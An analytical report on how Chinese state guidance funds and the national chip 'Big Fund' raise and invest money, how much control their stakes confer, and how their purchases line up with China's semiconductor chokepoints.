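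A budget reform pushed local governments toward guidance funds. In 2014 Beijing tightened the Budget Law and barred local governments from setting their own subsidy rates, as Cheng, Xu and Yang describe in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (2026). A higher-level treasury could also take money that local officials left unspent for two years, according to the Fudan University economist Lan, in *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China*. Guidance funds gave officials a permitted way to spend that money on companies. The funds managed roughly 40 billion yuan in 2013 and more than 1 trillion (about $150 billion) in 2016.

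### From a city budget to a company's shares

Suppose a city wants to support chip companies. Its finance bureau sets up a guidance fund with a target of 10 billion yuan, commits 2 billion from the budget and looks for outside investors to supply the other 8 billion. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) reports that most funds aim to raise 70 to 80 percent of their capital from outside investors. Officials call this money "social capital", a term that covers money from state-owned companies and state banks as well as private savings. To attract these investors, the city may give up part of its own return or promise to bear their losses.

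Most funds are limited partnerships. The city and the other investors are limited partners, who supply the capital and can lose no more than they put in. They leave investment decisions to the general partner, the firm that manages the fund. This firm may belong to the government, to private owners or to both. In Shenzhen, for example, the city government is the biggest shareholder in the firm that manages the city's large guidance fund, but it owns only 28 percent.

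The general partner typically charges 2 percent of the capital each year. It also keeps 20 percent of any profit left after the investors have received a basic return, often 8 percent a year. In Lan's example, an investor puts in 1 million yuan for two years. If the fund earns 500,000, the general partner receives 40,000 in fees and 60,000 of the profit. If the fund loses 500,000, it still receives the 40,000. The general partner therefore has a strong reason to seek profitable investments and loses little when one fails.

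Some funds buy shares in companies directly. Others act as parent funds and put their money into sub-funds, each with its own manager and outside investors. A private equity fund usually lasts seven to ten years. Before it closes, the manager sells the shares on the stock market, to another company or back to the founders, and the partners divide the proceeds.

The sub-funds multiply the city's money a second time. If the government contributes G, which is a fraction a of the parent fund, and the parent supplies a fraction b of its sub-funds, the total available for companies is

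total = G/(ab).

Suppose the budget provides 2 billion yuan, which is 20 percent of the parent fund, and the parent fund provides 20 percent of the sub-funds' capital. The parent fund then has 10 billion yuan and the sub-funds have 50 billion, so each yuan from the budget should bring in 24 more. The total depends heavily on these two shares. If outside investors are less willing to invest and both shares rise to 40 percent, the sub-funds have 12.5 billion yuan for the same 2 billion from the budget.

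The outside money also has to be new. In a 2016 audit of 235 funds in 16 provinces, private investors had supplied only 15 percent of the capital. If that share held in the example, 7.5 billion of the 50 billion yuan would be private, and the rest would have come from various parts of the state.

### How much of the money arrived?

By early 2020 China had 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion), according to Luong and colleagues. The funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 percent of the target. That is more than their reputation for failure might suggest, but foreign accounts that quote the target as China's spending still exaggerate it by a factor of more than two, and by more if some of the money raised didn't reach companies.

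*The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) is the fullest study of that question. It draws on records from Zero2IPO, a Chinese research firm that tracks private investment, and interviews with five people in Beijing, including fund executives, a think-tank official and an entrepreneur. Of 1,849 guidance funds in existence by 2021, only 26 percent had reached their fundraising target, and 61 percent were still raising money. Some 34 percent had a recorded investment in a company or sub-fund.

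The two-in-three figure probably overstates the share of funds that had made no investment, because Zero2IPO relies largely on public records and can miss deals. Government auditors examined 36 funds in 11 provinces and found that six, or one in six, had made no investment. Their sample was small, so the true share is uncertain. The fundraising gap is harder to dismiss, because the number of new funds peaked in 2016 and many had been looking for money for years.

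In 2016 Guiyang, the capital of the poor southern province of Guizhou, launched a fund that its backers expected to attract 100–150 billion yuan. The province wanted to become a centre for big data. It had cheap electricity, a cool climate and an ambitious leader, Chen Min'er, who persuaded companies such as Apple and Huawei to store data there. Chen moved to another post in 2017. By 2021 Wei and colleagues could find no investment by the fund. The province had data centres but few local businesses that needed data services, so there were few start-ups to invest in.

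Local leaders in China usually move on after a few years, and their successors gain more from announcing a new fund than from fixing an old one. Funds on the coast also raise money more easily. One executive told Wei and colleagues that governments in provinces such as Zhejiang and Jiangsu could mobilise up to 70 percent of a fund's target, while some northern governments contributed no more than 10 percent and left managers to raise the rest. The best managers could raise money elsewhere, so they didn't need to accept such terms.

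### Do fund managers want the state's money?

*Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) used an experiment to test how government ties affect an investor's appeal to Chinese fund managers. In late 2019, the researchers and Zero2IPO surveyed 688 managers, who each rated 20 hypothetical investors from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly varied the investors' size, location, government ties and other details to separate dislike of the state from dislike of, say, investors in remote provinces. They told managers to assume that every investor wanted to work with them. Zero2IPO promised to use the ratings to introduce managers to real investors, which gave the managers a reason to answer honestly.

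Government ties lowered an investor's rating by 0.11 points, from an average of about 6.4. This cancelled more than three-quarters of the advantage an investor gained from having already put at least 1 billion yuan into such funds. The penalty was largest for ties to the central government, at 0.33 points. Managers showed no clear dislike of local governments, which can help with permits and taxes. The whole effect came from private managers, and the most successful ones disliked state money most. In follow-up surveys, managers mainly complained about political interference in their investment decisions.

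In a parallel survey of 312 investors, by contrast, respondents preferred managers who already had government backers, by 0.65 points. State money can therefore attract other investors even while it puts off good managers.

The experiment covered fund managers, so it does not show what chip start-ups think of state shareholders. Managers also had more choice of investors in 2019, when foreigners were still putting large sums into Chinese technology. State-backed investors' share of the money in yuan funds rose from 20 percent in 2014 to 41 percent in 2023, according to a fund adviser quoted in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*. *Balancing safety returns and local economic benefits* (Yue, 2025) puts government funds' share of China's private investment market at more than 80 percent.

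Much of the difference probably comes from how people define a state investor. Colonnelli and colleagues count any investor with even a small government shareholding, and their averages imply that such investors supplied about four-fifths of the money in 2015–19. A stricter definition would give a much lower figure. Under either definition, a manager who refuses all state money now has few other sources of capital.

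### Do the funds pick good companies?

Government funds earn somewhat lower financial returns than private funds. In Colonnelli and colleagues' data, managers with any government ownership reported a median annual return of 23.5 percent for 2015–19, against 31.2 percent for private managers. The gap remained after they adjusted for each manager's size and location. These returns are self-reported and include unsold stakes, so the gap between the two groups is more reliable than either figure. Fei (2018) also found that government funds underperformed in 1999–2013, although a central programme in those years doubled the number of successful companies by increasing local investment.

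A lower return isn't necessarily a failure, since the case for public money is that it funds what private investors neglect. It is harder to tell whether the companies would have done as well without it. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2025) traced government venture capital through layers of funds to the companies that received it. According to a Stanford summary of their work, SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, government funds invested $912 billion over about a decade, 23 percent of it in AI-related firms. The funds tended to choose AI firms that had produced less software than the ones private investors chose. After the investment, these firms' software output grew faster than that of privately backed firms but remained lower in total.

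Growth from a low base is easier, so it is weak evidence that officials spotted hidden talent. Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both government and private investment, 71 percent received the government's first. Private investors may have treated government investment as a sign that a firm had official support, which would be valuable in a market with little reliable information. They may also have invested later because they prefer more mature firms.

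Cheng and colleagues come closer to measuring cause and effect by using the 2014 budget reform, which most affected the cities that had relied most on subsidies. A city whose subsidies had been 1 percent higher relative to its economy made about 0.38 percent more government venture investments after the reform. It also had 0.35 percent more private ones, which suggests that public money attracted private money overall. Later patents in these cities received more citations, a rough sign of quality. The number of patents granted also rose, but that result disappeared when the researchers allowed for different trends between provinces.

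The same cities had about 0.08 percent fewer new companies for each 1 percent of earlier subsidies. Zhang (2025), in *The Hidden Trade-off in Public Venture Capital*, reports a similar pattern across 280 cities over 20 years, with more early-stage investment but fewer new firms. The funds may make it harder for entrepreneurs to do business in industries that officials don't favour. But the cities Cheng and colleagues studied were also losing subsidies while gaining funds, so some of the missing companies may have been ones that only a subsidy would have kept alive. Their results are good evidence that funds work better than the old subsidies, but they can't show that funds work better than leaving the money with taxpayers.

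They also found that government funds prefer older and larger companies than private funds do. An official may face an investigation for losing public money on a start-up, but no penalty for missing a great investment. This caution matters for chokepoints because a company developing something nobody in China has made before has no track record to reassure officials.

### Banks, city companies and insurers

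Banks supply far more money to Chinese companies as a whole than guidance funds do, and the state owns the largest banks. The central bank steers their lending by offering them low-interest loans if they lend to approved kinds of borrower, a practice known as relending. It has expanded relending for technology and equipment upgrades to 1.2 trillion yuan and cut the interest rate to 1.25 percent, according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026). Small and medium-sized technology firms had 3.63 trillion yuan in outstanding loans at the end of 2025, a fifth more than a year earlier, though some of that is ordinary commercial lending that would have happened anyway. State banks have also lent for acquisitions abroad.

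Loans suit a company that already sells something and can pay interest, such as a chip factory buying machines, but are a poor fit for a laboratory with an unproven machine. Local governments often combine loans with equity. A fund in the city of Weifang helped a gearbox maker, Shengrui, build a production line with 13.2 million yuan in shares and 100 million in debt, an official told a Chinese interviewer whom Luong and colleagues quote. Officials had found the project first and then set up the fund for it.

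Cities and provinces also own investment companies. They created some of these to borrow for roads and housing when local governments could not borrow directly from banks. Others specialise in industry. For example, Beijing Yizhuang State Investment bought shares in BOE, which became the world's largest maker of display panels. Such a company can invest in a factory, manage a guidance fund and invest as a limited partner in funds that others manage. The same public money can therefore appear under several names, so anyone adding up published fund sizes may count it more than once.

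Insurers can invest money for much longer than most investors can, because a life insurer may not have to pay a customer for decades. Chinese officials want more of this money in technology, and at a 2025 press conference they encouraged insurers to invest in major national science projects, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. But insurers must eventually pay their customers, which limits how much they can risk on unproven companies.

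### The search for patient capital

The Chinese leadership is aware of most of the complaints about its funds. In January 2025 the cabinet addressed many of them in the *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025). It told venture funds to help solve "chokepoint" problems and to invest early and for long periods. It also told governments not to judge a manager by the profit or loss of a single project or year, and to excuse officials for failed investments if they had followed the rules.

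Other provisions aimed to limit competition between cities for companies. Many local funds require the managers they back to invest a minimum amount locally, so a promising company may have to move its office or build a second factory to qualify for investment. The cabinet encouraged governments to reduce or abolish these quotas and forbade them to set up funds to lure companies. Counties now need permission from a higher level of government to start a fund, and no government should run two funds for the same industry.

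In January 2026 the national planning agency and three other departments added rules on how government investment funds may use their money. Ouyang and Zhang (2026), in *Govt funds for investment in reform focus*, report that funds may not trade derivatives, guarantee companies' debts or disguise loans as share purchases in ways that add to hidden local debt. The planning agency will also grade funds on how well they serve national priorities. Managers need freedom to fail over many years, but closer grading gives them another reason to avoid projects that might look bad.

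In December 2025 the central government launched a larger fund of its own, a national venture capital guidance fund with 100 billion yuan of central money and chips among its targets, according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). The fund aims to mobilise 1 trillion yuan, ten times the central contribution, which is a lower multiple than the 25 in the earlier example. The money passes through three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, and then into sub-funds. Ouyang (2025), in *State VC fund primed to back future sectors*, puts the regional funds' total at more than 50 billion yuan, while China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) gives more than 50 billion each. The second figure is more plausible, because a total of 50 billion would be only half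 the central government's contribution.

Smaller chip funds followed in 2026, called "patient capital", meaning money whose owners will wait many years for a return. In June, the memory maker CXMT, the online retailer Alibaba, the toolmaker AMEC and other investors set up a fund of 3.91 billion yuan ($577 million) (Cao, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*, 2026). CXMT's subsidiary holds 30 percent, a trust company from Dongguan 29.4 percent, a fund backed by the city of Shanghai 20 percent, an Alibaba affiliate 10.2 percent and AMEC 7.7 percent. In July, the state-owned insurer China Life announced a 5 billion yuan chip fund with a sister company (Feng, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*, 2026). That week, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal published three commentaries praising patient capital.

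The two funds together have about $1.3 billion, roughly an eighth of the cost of one advanced chip plant, so they can support designers and toolmakers but not a factory. The Diplomat (2025) argues that state money is impatient in practice. Some state investors require founders to buy back the investors' shares if the company misses its targets, which makes the investment more like a loan and puts pressure on the company when it is already struggling. It is too early to know how the 2026 funds will behave, since none has yet had to decide what to do about a failing company.

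### How much control does a minority stake give?

In the earlier example, the city's budget supplied 20 percent of the parent fund, which supplied 20 percent of the sub-fund, so 4 percent of the sub-fund's money came from the city. If the sub-fund buys 15 percent of a chip company, the city has indirectly paid for 0.6 percent of the company. But the sub-fund's general partner votes the whole 15 percent. If the general partner is a state-owned company, the state controls a voting stake 25 times as large as the stake the city paid for.

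A 15 percent stake is rarely enough to win a shareholder vote alone. Chinese law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's charter, alter its capital or approve a merger, so a shareholder with more than a third can block these decisions. A smaller investor can obtain similar powers by contract. In 2021 a state entity bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. That purchase concerned control of online media and did not involve a guidance fund, but it shows that the size of a stake may be a poor measure of the investor's influence.

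The rules and people that govern guidance funds support the view that the funds are instruments of the state. The January 2026 rules require funds to choose industries that national catalogues encourage. Under a 2018 grading system that Wei and colleagues describe, policy goals made up half of a fund's score while it was investing. Financial returns counted only when the fund closed, and then made up a fifth of the score. In a Zero2IPO survey, officials had the final say on investments in 29 percent of funds and joined the investment committee in 25 percent. The other partners in a fund are often state bodies too. Li and Ban (2025), in *Financing Technological Innovation in China*, treat this joint ownership as a form of statecraft that distinguishes China's funds from public venture capital in Europe or South Korea.

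Many of these funds can also reasonably be regarded as fairly ordinary investors. Their managers earn more when companies succeed, and limited partners have few legal rights over individual investments. Cheng and colleagues found that government funds invest in much the same industries as private ones, apart from a preference for manufacturing. "The state" also includes hundreds of cities that want jobs and tax revenue for themselves. Beijing has had to forbid them to poach each other's companies, which suggests that they were not all carrying out a national plan.

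The evidence that the state influences where money goes is much stronger than the evidence that it controls what companies do afterwards. None of these studies measures whether a guidance fund made a company share its technology, refuse a customer or change its products. The government can also demand such things through its control of permits, land and much of the available credit, and a 2017 law obliges all Chinese organisations, whoever owns them, to assist intelligence work. A company with no state shareholders may therefore be no freer to refuse these demands than one with several.

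It can be hard to determine how much of a fund belongs to the state. Shanghai's government backs a 20 percent stake in the CXMT fund. But CXMT itself has large state shareholders, including the Big Fund, China's central chip fund, and counting CXMT's stake in the fund as state money would raise the total to 50 percent. The Dongguan trust company holds another 29.4 percent, and trust companies often invest for clients whose names do not appear in the register.

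## How do China's chip funds choose their targets?

The Big Fund's three phases have a combined registered capital of 687 billion yuan (about $100 billion). Its managers rarely explain why they bought a particular stake. Chinese officials and state media have been more open about which technologies they think the country lacks, so outsiders can compare those technologies with what the fund has bought.

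### The 35 stranglehold technologies

In April 2018, the month Washington cut ZTE off from U.S. suppliers, Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper under China's science ministry, began a series on technologies that China had to import. It had published 35 articles by July, according to The Register's *Revealed the semi secret list of techs*. The most detailed public summary is the PRC Ministry of Education's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2020). China's best lithography machine could print features of 90 nm, about the standard of a 2004 Pentium 4 processor, while foreign machines had reached a dozen or so nanometers. Chinese chip-design (EDA) software worked on the same principles as American software but did not support the newest manufacturing processes.

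Only four of the 35 entries are plainly about chips: lithography machines, chips themselves, radio components for phones, and EDA. Two more, photoresist and ultra-precision polishing, matter to chip factories, although the newspaper discussed photoresist mainly as a material for display panels. The rest range from landing-gear steel to reagents for drug research. The list has no entry for HBM, advanced packaging, or etching and deposition machines.

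The newspaper blamed domestic problems as well as foreign governments. CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* notes that many Chinese companies chose foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and that many university breakthroughs never became products. The articles described three remedies already in use: original research, reverse engineering and buying companies.

An investment fund can remove some of these obstacles more easily than others. Chinese firms could not make large plates of indium tin oxide, a coating material for screens, partly because a suitable imported machine cost 10 million yuan, which small companies could not afford. A fund could solve that problem by paying for the machine. Money would help less with the cutters that resurface railway tracks, because Chinese engineers knew which metals the alloy contained but not the proportions or how to combine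 them. Buying shares in a supplier will not persuade a customer that distrusts Chinese parts, though the state might have more influence if it also owned shares in the customer.

### From a list to a five-year plan

In April 2019 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds basic research, used its emergency programme to commission a study of how to escape chokepoints. Within a month of the call for applications, the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, its register of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. China Brief's *Chokepoint Consortium* (2023) describes the project, which gave six lead scholars a year to study one general topic and five narrower ones. The general topic had a budget of only 250,000 yuan ($35,000), so the foundation was paying for advice rather than laboratory work.

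Chen Jin of Tsinghua University led the general study. Chen and a co-author argued that existing ministries could not coordinate the work and that China needed a higher-level body to direct it. The Communist Party created a central science and technology commission in 2023. Zhang Zhihe of Shaanxi Normal University, who studied chips, proposed identifying chokepoints by combining patent data with repeated surveys of experts. Zhang's team recommended more money for research, training for engineers, and closer work between universities and companies. According to the university, eight senior officials assessed the team's reports, and one confidential report went to Liu He, then a vice premier.

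China Brief cautions that the government was probably already considering many of these ideas, so the choice of advisers may have mattered more than their advice. Zhang's team worked closely with Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a flash-memory maker that was in the Big Fund's portfolio and needed more state money. Executives from YMTC, the foundry SMIC and the toolmaker NAURA later proposed a five-year roadmap for the industry, according to Chinascope. They wanted 80 percent self-sufficiency, a 7 nm production line using only Chinese machines, and a Chinese equivalent of ASML. The Big Fund has also invested in SMIC and NAURA. Engineers at the three companies know better than most officials which foreign parts they cannot replace, but they also have an obvious stake in which parts the state treats as priorities.

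Five-year plans turn such concerns into official priorities. The 2021–25 national plan made self-reliance a central theme, and the 2026–30 plan named semiconductors as a strategic priority. Ministries and cities then write their own plans. In its *Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry* (2025), the industry ministry (MIIT) called for more import substitution in chips, industrial control systems and satellite navigation. Shanghai's plan of August 2026 promised advanced chip-design software (EDA), high-performance computing chips and reusable circuit designs, according to the city government's *Shanghai unveils five-year plan for new industrialization and modern industrial system* (2026).

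The national plan for electronics manufacturing followed in September 2026. Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) reports that the plan has 17 tasks, and that "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" is the first of those for strengthening the industrial base. By 2030 the industry is supposed to have annual revenue of more than 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion), up by about half, and to spend 3.5 percent of revenue on research. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a Beijing research institute, told the newspaper that the text explicitly includes "solving choke points".

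The chip task covers processors, memory, analog chips, old and new manufacturing processes, EDA, and experimental materials such as gallium oxide and diamond, so a fund manager could use it to justify almost any chip investment. The breadth is partly deliberate, since a gap at any step can stop production, but the fund must still decide which gaps to address first. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the national plan doubts that this choice matters much for the most advanced chips, because the remaining problem is an engineering one that the state can do little more to speed up.

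### Three phases of the Big Fund

The Big Fund's purpose has changed with each round of fundraising. The table compares the three phases.

| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 2014 | 2019 | May 2024 |
| Registered capital | 138.7 billion yuan | 204 billion yuan | 344 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Finance ministry, about 36%; China Development Bank's investment arm, 22%; China Tobacco, 11% | Finance ministry and China Development Bank's investment arm, about 11% each; China Tobacco; local state companies | Finance ministry, 17%; China Development Bank's investment arm, 10.5%; five large state banks, about 6% each |
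| Main purpose | Build chip factories | Expand factories and memory; add suppliers | Equipment, materials, packaging and AI chips |
| Examples | SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | Piotech's bonding unit, TsingMicro |

Phase I put 60 to 70 percent of its money into manufacturing and only about 1 percent each into equipment and materials, according to TrendForce's *China’s “Big Fund III” Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025). That is 83 to 97 billion yuan for factories and 1.4 billion for equipment makers. The official targets help explain the imbalance. China wanted to make 40 percent of its own chips by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*. Because these targets measure chip production, a new factory counts towards them as soon as it starts production, even if its machines are American and Japanese, while a Chinese etching machine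 counts only once it is used to make chips.

Starting with manufacturing was reasonable, because a toolmaker needs factories in which to test its machines. But it also gave China expensive plants that foreign governments could cut off from parts. Phase II therefore invested more in suppliers as American restrictions grew, though manufacturing remained its priority. It invested $1.5 billion in SMIC and increased support for the DRAM maker CXMT.

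Phase III is larger than the first two phases combined. China's biggest banks joined as shareholders for the first time, and five of them together hold about 30 percent of the capital, the Taipei Times reported. By mid-2025 the fund had collected only part of its registered capital, which does not have to be paid in all at once. Bloomberg attributed the delay to officials becoming more selective after earlier spending produced few breakthroughs, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to pivot $50 billion chip fund to fighting U.S. squeeze*. Officials expected the shortfall to be temporary.

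Much of the money passes through three sub-funds. Guotou Jixin, with 71 billion yuan, invests in equipment and materials. Huaxin Dingxin, with about 93 billion, has mainly invested in packaging and reusable circuit designs. The National AI Industry Investment Fund has 60 billion. TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) describes AI computing chips as the last of Phase III's three tracks and names three designers that Phase III has backed: YunSilicon, TsingMicro and Beijing Aijieko Xin. The designers use different approaches, which spreads the risk that one will fail.

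In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Phase III would concentrate on lithography and EDA, the widest gaps in Chinese chip-making. The likely recipients included Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes lithography machines, and the EDA company Empyrean. The fund also planned to encourage mergers to create larger firms that could afford more research. But none of the Phase III purchases TrendForce named in August 2026 was in lithography or EDA. The fund may have invested in them without publicity, since a public stake could attract American sanctions. It may also have found little to buy. China has very few firms that make complete lithography machines, and Huawei, which reportedly wants to develop its own, probably does not need the fund's money.

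### A bet on bonding memory chips

The first Phase III investment to become public was in a company with almost no sales. In September 2025 Piotech, a maker of deposition machines, announced that its subsidiary Piotech Jianke would raise up to 1.04 billion yuan. Guotou Jixin agreed to contribute up to 450 million yuan, about $63 million. The deal valued the subsidiary at 2.5 billion yuan before the new money, so Guotou Jixin would own about 12.7 percent if the subsidiary raised the full amount.

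Piotech Jianke had revenue of 1.1 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and lost 37.5 million yuan. At that rate, Guotou Jixin's contribution alone would cover six years of losses. But the fund knew the parent company, Piotech, well, having identified it as a target in 2014.

The subsidiary develops machines for hybrid bonding, a way of joining chips without solder. An HBM manufacturer normally connects the memory chips in a stack with thousands of solder bumps. Each layer of bumps takes up height, and the gaps between chips trap heat. Hybrid bonding removes the gaps. The factory polishes two surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, with copper contacts sitting slightly below the surrounding glass. It cleans the surfaces, treats them with plasma and presses them together, and the glass sticks at room temperature. Heating then makes the copper expand until the contacts meet and fuse.

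An HBM4 stack can be at most 775 micrometres tall. If each layer of solder is 12 micrometres thick, removing 16 layers frees 192 micrometres, about a quarter of the maximum height, which the manufacturer can use for more memory chips. The contacts can also sit closer together, so more data can pass between chips at once. But even a speck of dust can hold the surfaces apart. If 99 percent of layers bond correctly, only 85 percent of 16-layer stacks work (0.99¹⁶).

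Piotech Jianke therefore addresses the bottleneck in assembling tall stacks. Foreign companies such as Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria lead the market for the machines that do this. Washington restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, the month Guotou Jixin was registered, so Chinese AI chip designers now need a domestic source.

Bonding is probably not the main obstacle to China making HBM today. The memory industry's standards body raised the height limit for HBM4 from 720 to 775 micrometres, and the leading manufacturers have mostly kept using solder. A Chinese company could do the same if it could make good enough memory chips and drill and fill the holes through them. The investment makes more sense as preparation for later generations of HBM, and as a way to get more performance without EUV machines by stacking chips. YMTC is a plausible early customer because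 it already bonds wafers this way to make flash memory. Two other Chinese firms, MaxWell and King Semi, are developing similar machines, so the fund is not relying on a single company for the technology.

### What the fund owns and what it is selling

The older phases still own large parts of China's biggest chipmakers. Phase I owns 11.97 percent of YMTC and Phase II owns 11.38 percent, a combined stake of more than 23 percent. Phase II also directly owns about 8.73 percent of CXMT, though that figure may predate the company's 2026 stock-market listing, when new shares would have diluted the stake.

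The Big Fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder in June 2026, according to *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record Star Market buyout* (Cao, 2026). SMIC had owned 51 percent of a Beijing subsidiary that runs some of its most important factories, and the Big Fund and four other investors had owned the rest. SMIC gave the five investors 547 million new shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion), in exchange for their stakes. The deal was the largest takeover on Shanghai's Star Market, an exchange for technology companies.

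The exchange gave SMIC all of the subsidiary's future profits but no cash for new machines. The Big Fund traded its stake in the subsidiary, an unlisted factory company, for listed shares, which are much easier to sell. Cao nevertheless presents the deal as evidence that Beijing still relies on the Big Fund to finance expansion.

The Chip Big Fund was already selling other holdings. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*, which summarises Caixin reporting, lists several sales since early February 2026. The fund planned to sell up to 2 percent of Anlogic, a designer of reprogrammable chips in which it held 5.73 percent. It also planned to sell up to 3 percent of National Silicon Industry Group, a Shanghai wafer maker in which it held 15.49 percent and which China Policy calls "Shanghai Siltronic". It cut its stakes in the network-chip designer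 Centec from 14.6 to 14 percent and in the wireless-chip designer Telink from 6.93 to 5.97 percent.

Phase I of the fund is more than 11 years old and has to sell its stakes before it closes, whether or not the companies have caught up. This is a simpler explanation for the stake sales than the one some investors gave, that the first two phases had completed their historical mission. The companies' circumstances don't fit the investors' explanation very well. Anlogic expected to lose 230–280 million yuan in 2025, and American firms still dominate its market. Large silicon wafers come mainly from Japan and a few other countries. Most of the stake sales are small, so the fund remains an important shareholder.

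Corruption cases have changed how the fund is managed. Starting in July 2022, Chinese investigators detained several of the people who ran it, including Ding Wenwu, its former general manager, and Lu Jun, the former president of its management company. Both were still awaiting trial when China Policy wrote its summary in 2026. One company, Sino IC Capital, had managed most of the first two phases, but Phase III uses separate managers for its sub-funds, so each has less power over the money.

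Chip investors told Caixin that they expected Phase III to be more cautious after the crackdown. The fund's slow start is consistent with that. It began in May 2024 but made its first public investment 16 months later. Late payments from shareholders and disappointment with earlier results could also explain much of the delay. Fear of investigation may also push managers toward established companies, but the Piotech investment suggests that they will still take technical risks, at least with a company they have known for a decade.

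### How closely do the purchases match the weaknesses?

The 2018 list is a poor guide to Phase III's purchases. The table compares the list with some investments that have become public.

| Investment | Product | On the 2018 list? | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piotech Jianke | Machines that bond chips | No | HBM and advanced packaging |
| Anhui Juhe | Packaging substrates | No | Advanced packaging |
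| Tiansui Xinyuan | Image-processing designs for cars | Only as "chips" | Doubtful |
| TsingMicro, YunSilicon, Aijieko Xin | AI and networking chips | Only as "chips" | Dependence on Nvidia |
| Compart | Gas-flow parts for chip-making machines | No | Equipment parts |
| Hua Hong's Wuxi plant | Chips made with specialty processes | Only as "chips" | Mostly capacity |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Kling | AI models and video generation | No | None that foreigners control |

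Several of the mismatches are to the fund's credit. HBM and advanced packaging became much more important after the AI boom began, and a fund that stuck to the 2018 list would have missed them. Some of the listed weaknesses have also disappeared. In 2018 an American firm dominated the world market for lidar, the laser sensors used in self-driving cars, but Chinese companies now lead it. The Big Fund was never meant to deal with aircraft steel or medical scanners, so their absence is weak evidence about how it chooses targets.

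Other companies may use their own shares to address a weakness on the list. In March 2026 AMEC, a toolmaker that the Big Fund had backed, agreed to buy 64.69 percent of Hangzhou Zhonggui, which makes wafer-polishing machines. AMEC's filing puts the price at 1.576 billion yuan, almost all payable in new AMEC shares. Polishing was number 31 on the list, and the purchase fits the fund's hope that large Chinese toolmakers will absorb smaller ones.

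Compart, based in Singapore, is unusual because it supplies foreign toolmakers as well as Chinese ones. It has more than 70 percent of the world market for one type of gas-flow block, according to 券商中国's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026). In 2025 the Chinese parts maker Fortune Precision and other investors put 2.17 billion yuan into a purchase vehicle, borrowed another 1 billion from a bank, and took control of Compart's parent company. Guotou Jixin joined the vehicle in July 2026. The investment could help Chinese machines, but it also gives Chinese owners control of a supplier that other countries' toolmakers depend on.

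The Hua Hong investment fits the chokepoint explanation less well. In August 2026 TrendForce, citing the Chinese trade publication ijiwei, reported that Phase III had moved away from mature factories. Two months later Huaxin Dingxin took 15 percent of a company building a large mature factory in Wuxi, as 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026) reported. The plant will process about 55,000 wafers a month for products such as power and analog chips, which do not need the finest circuit patterns. The company's registered capital is $4.17 billion, so the stake has a face value of about $625 million, or more than 4 billion yuan, which is over nine times the maximum investment in Piotech Jianke.

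The AI fund has moved even further from the chokepoints. Phase III supplied 60 billion of the AI fund's 60.06 billion yuan, about 17 percent of Phase III's capital. An industry ministry official said in October 2026 that the AI fund had backed a number of good projects, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), but the government has not published a list. *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), by the Chinese trade account 战投观察, identifies about 16 investments from company records and news reports, including the AI developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, the video generator Kling and several robot makers. The amounts visible in those sources total about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund.

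DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, of which the AI fund supplied only about 1 billion, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资，AI赛道再添重磅催化* (2026). The founder put in 20 billion and the internet company Tencent 10 billion, so DeepSeek did not need the state's money. The state may have wanted influence over a prominent company, or a share of its profits. A successful AI developer could also buy Chinese processors and help their designers improve them, although a 0.28 percent stake gives the fund little power to insist on this.

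The Hua Hong stake, the AI fund's visible spending and the two equipment and design deals with published prices total a little over 10 billion yuan. More than 90 percent of that went to a specialty chip factory and to a fund that has mostly bought AI and robotics companies. But the total is only about 3 percent of Phase III's capital and excludes every chip investment with an undisclosed price, so a few large lithography purchases could reverse the proportions.

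The Wuxi plant may help Chinese toolmakers more than its products suggest. The 2018 articles attributed many dependencies to Chinese buyers' preference for foreign suppliers, and the Big Fund now owns shares in both Chinese buyers and Chinese suppliers. It could press SMIC, YMTC, CXMT and Hua Hong to test machines from the toolmakers in its portfolio. Specialty chips are a good place to start because an unfamiliar machine is more likely to meet their requirements than those of a 3 nm processor. But the published terms do not require the Wuxi plant to buy Chinese equipment, and if it buys mostly imported machines, the fund will have repeated the main weakness of Phase I.

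## How has Chinese state money reached American and allied technology firms?

A Chinese company can also get technology by buying a foreign company instead of developing a substitute. The buyer gets working designs, experienced engineers and existing customers as soon as the deal closes. Between 2014 and 2018, Chinese buyers bid for dozens of foreign chip and robotics companies, often with loans from state banks, until foreign governments began to block such deals more often.

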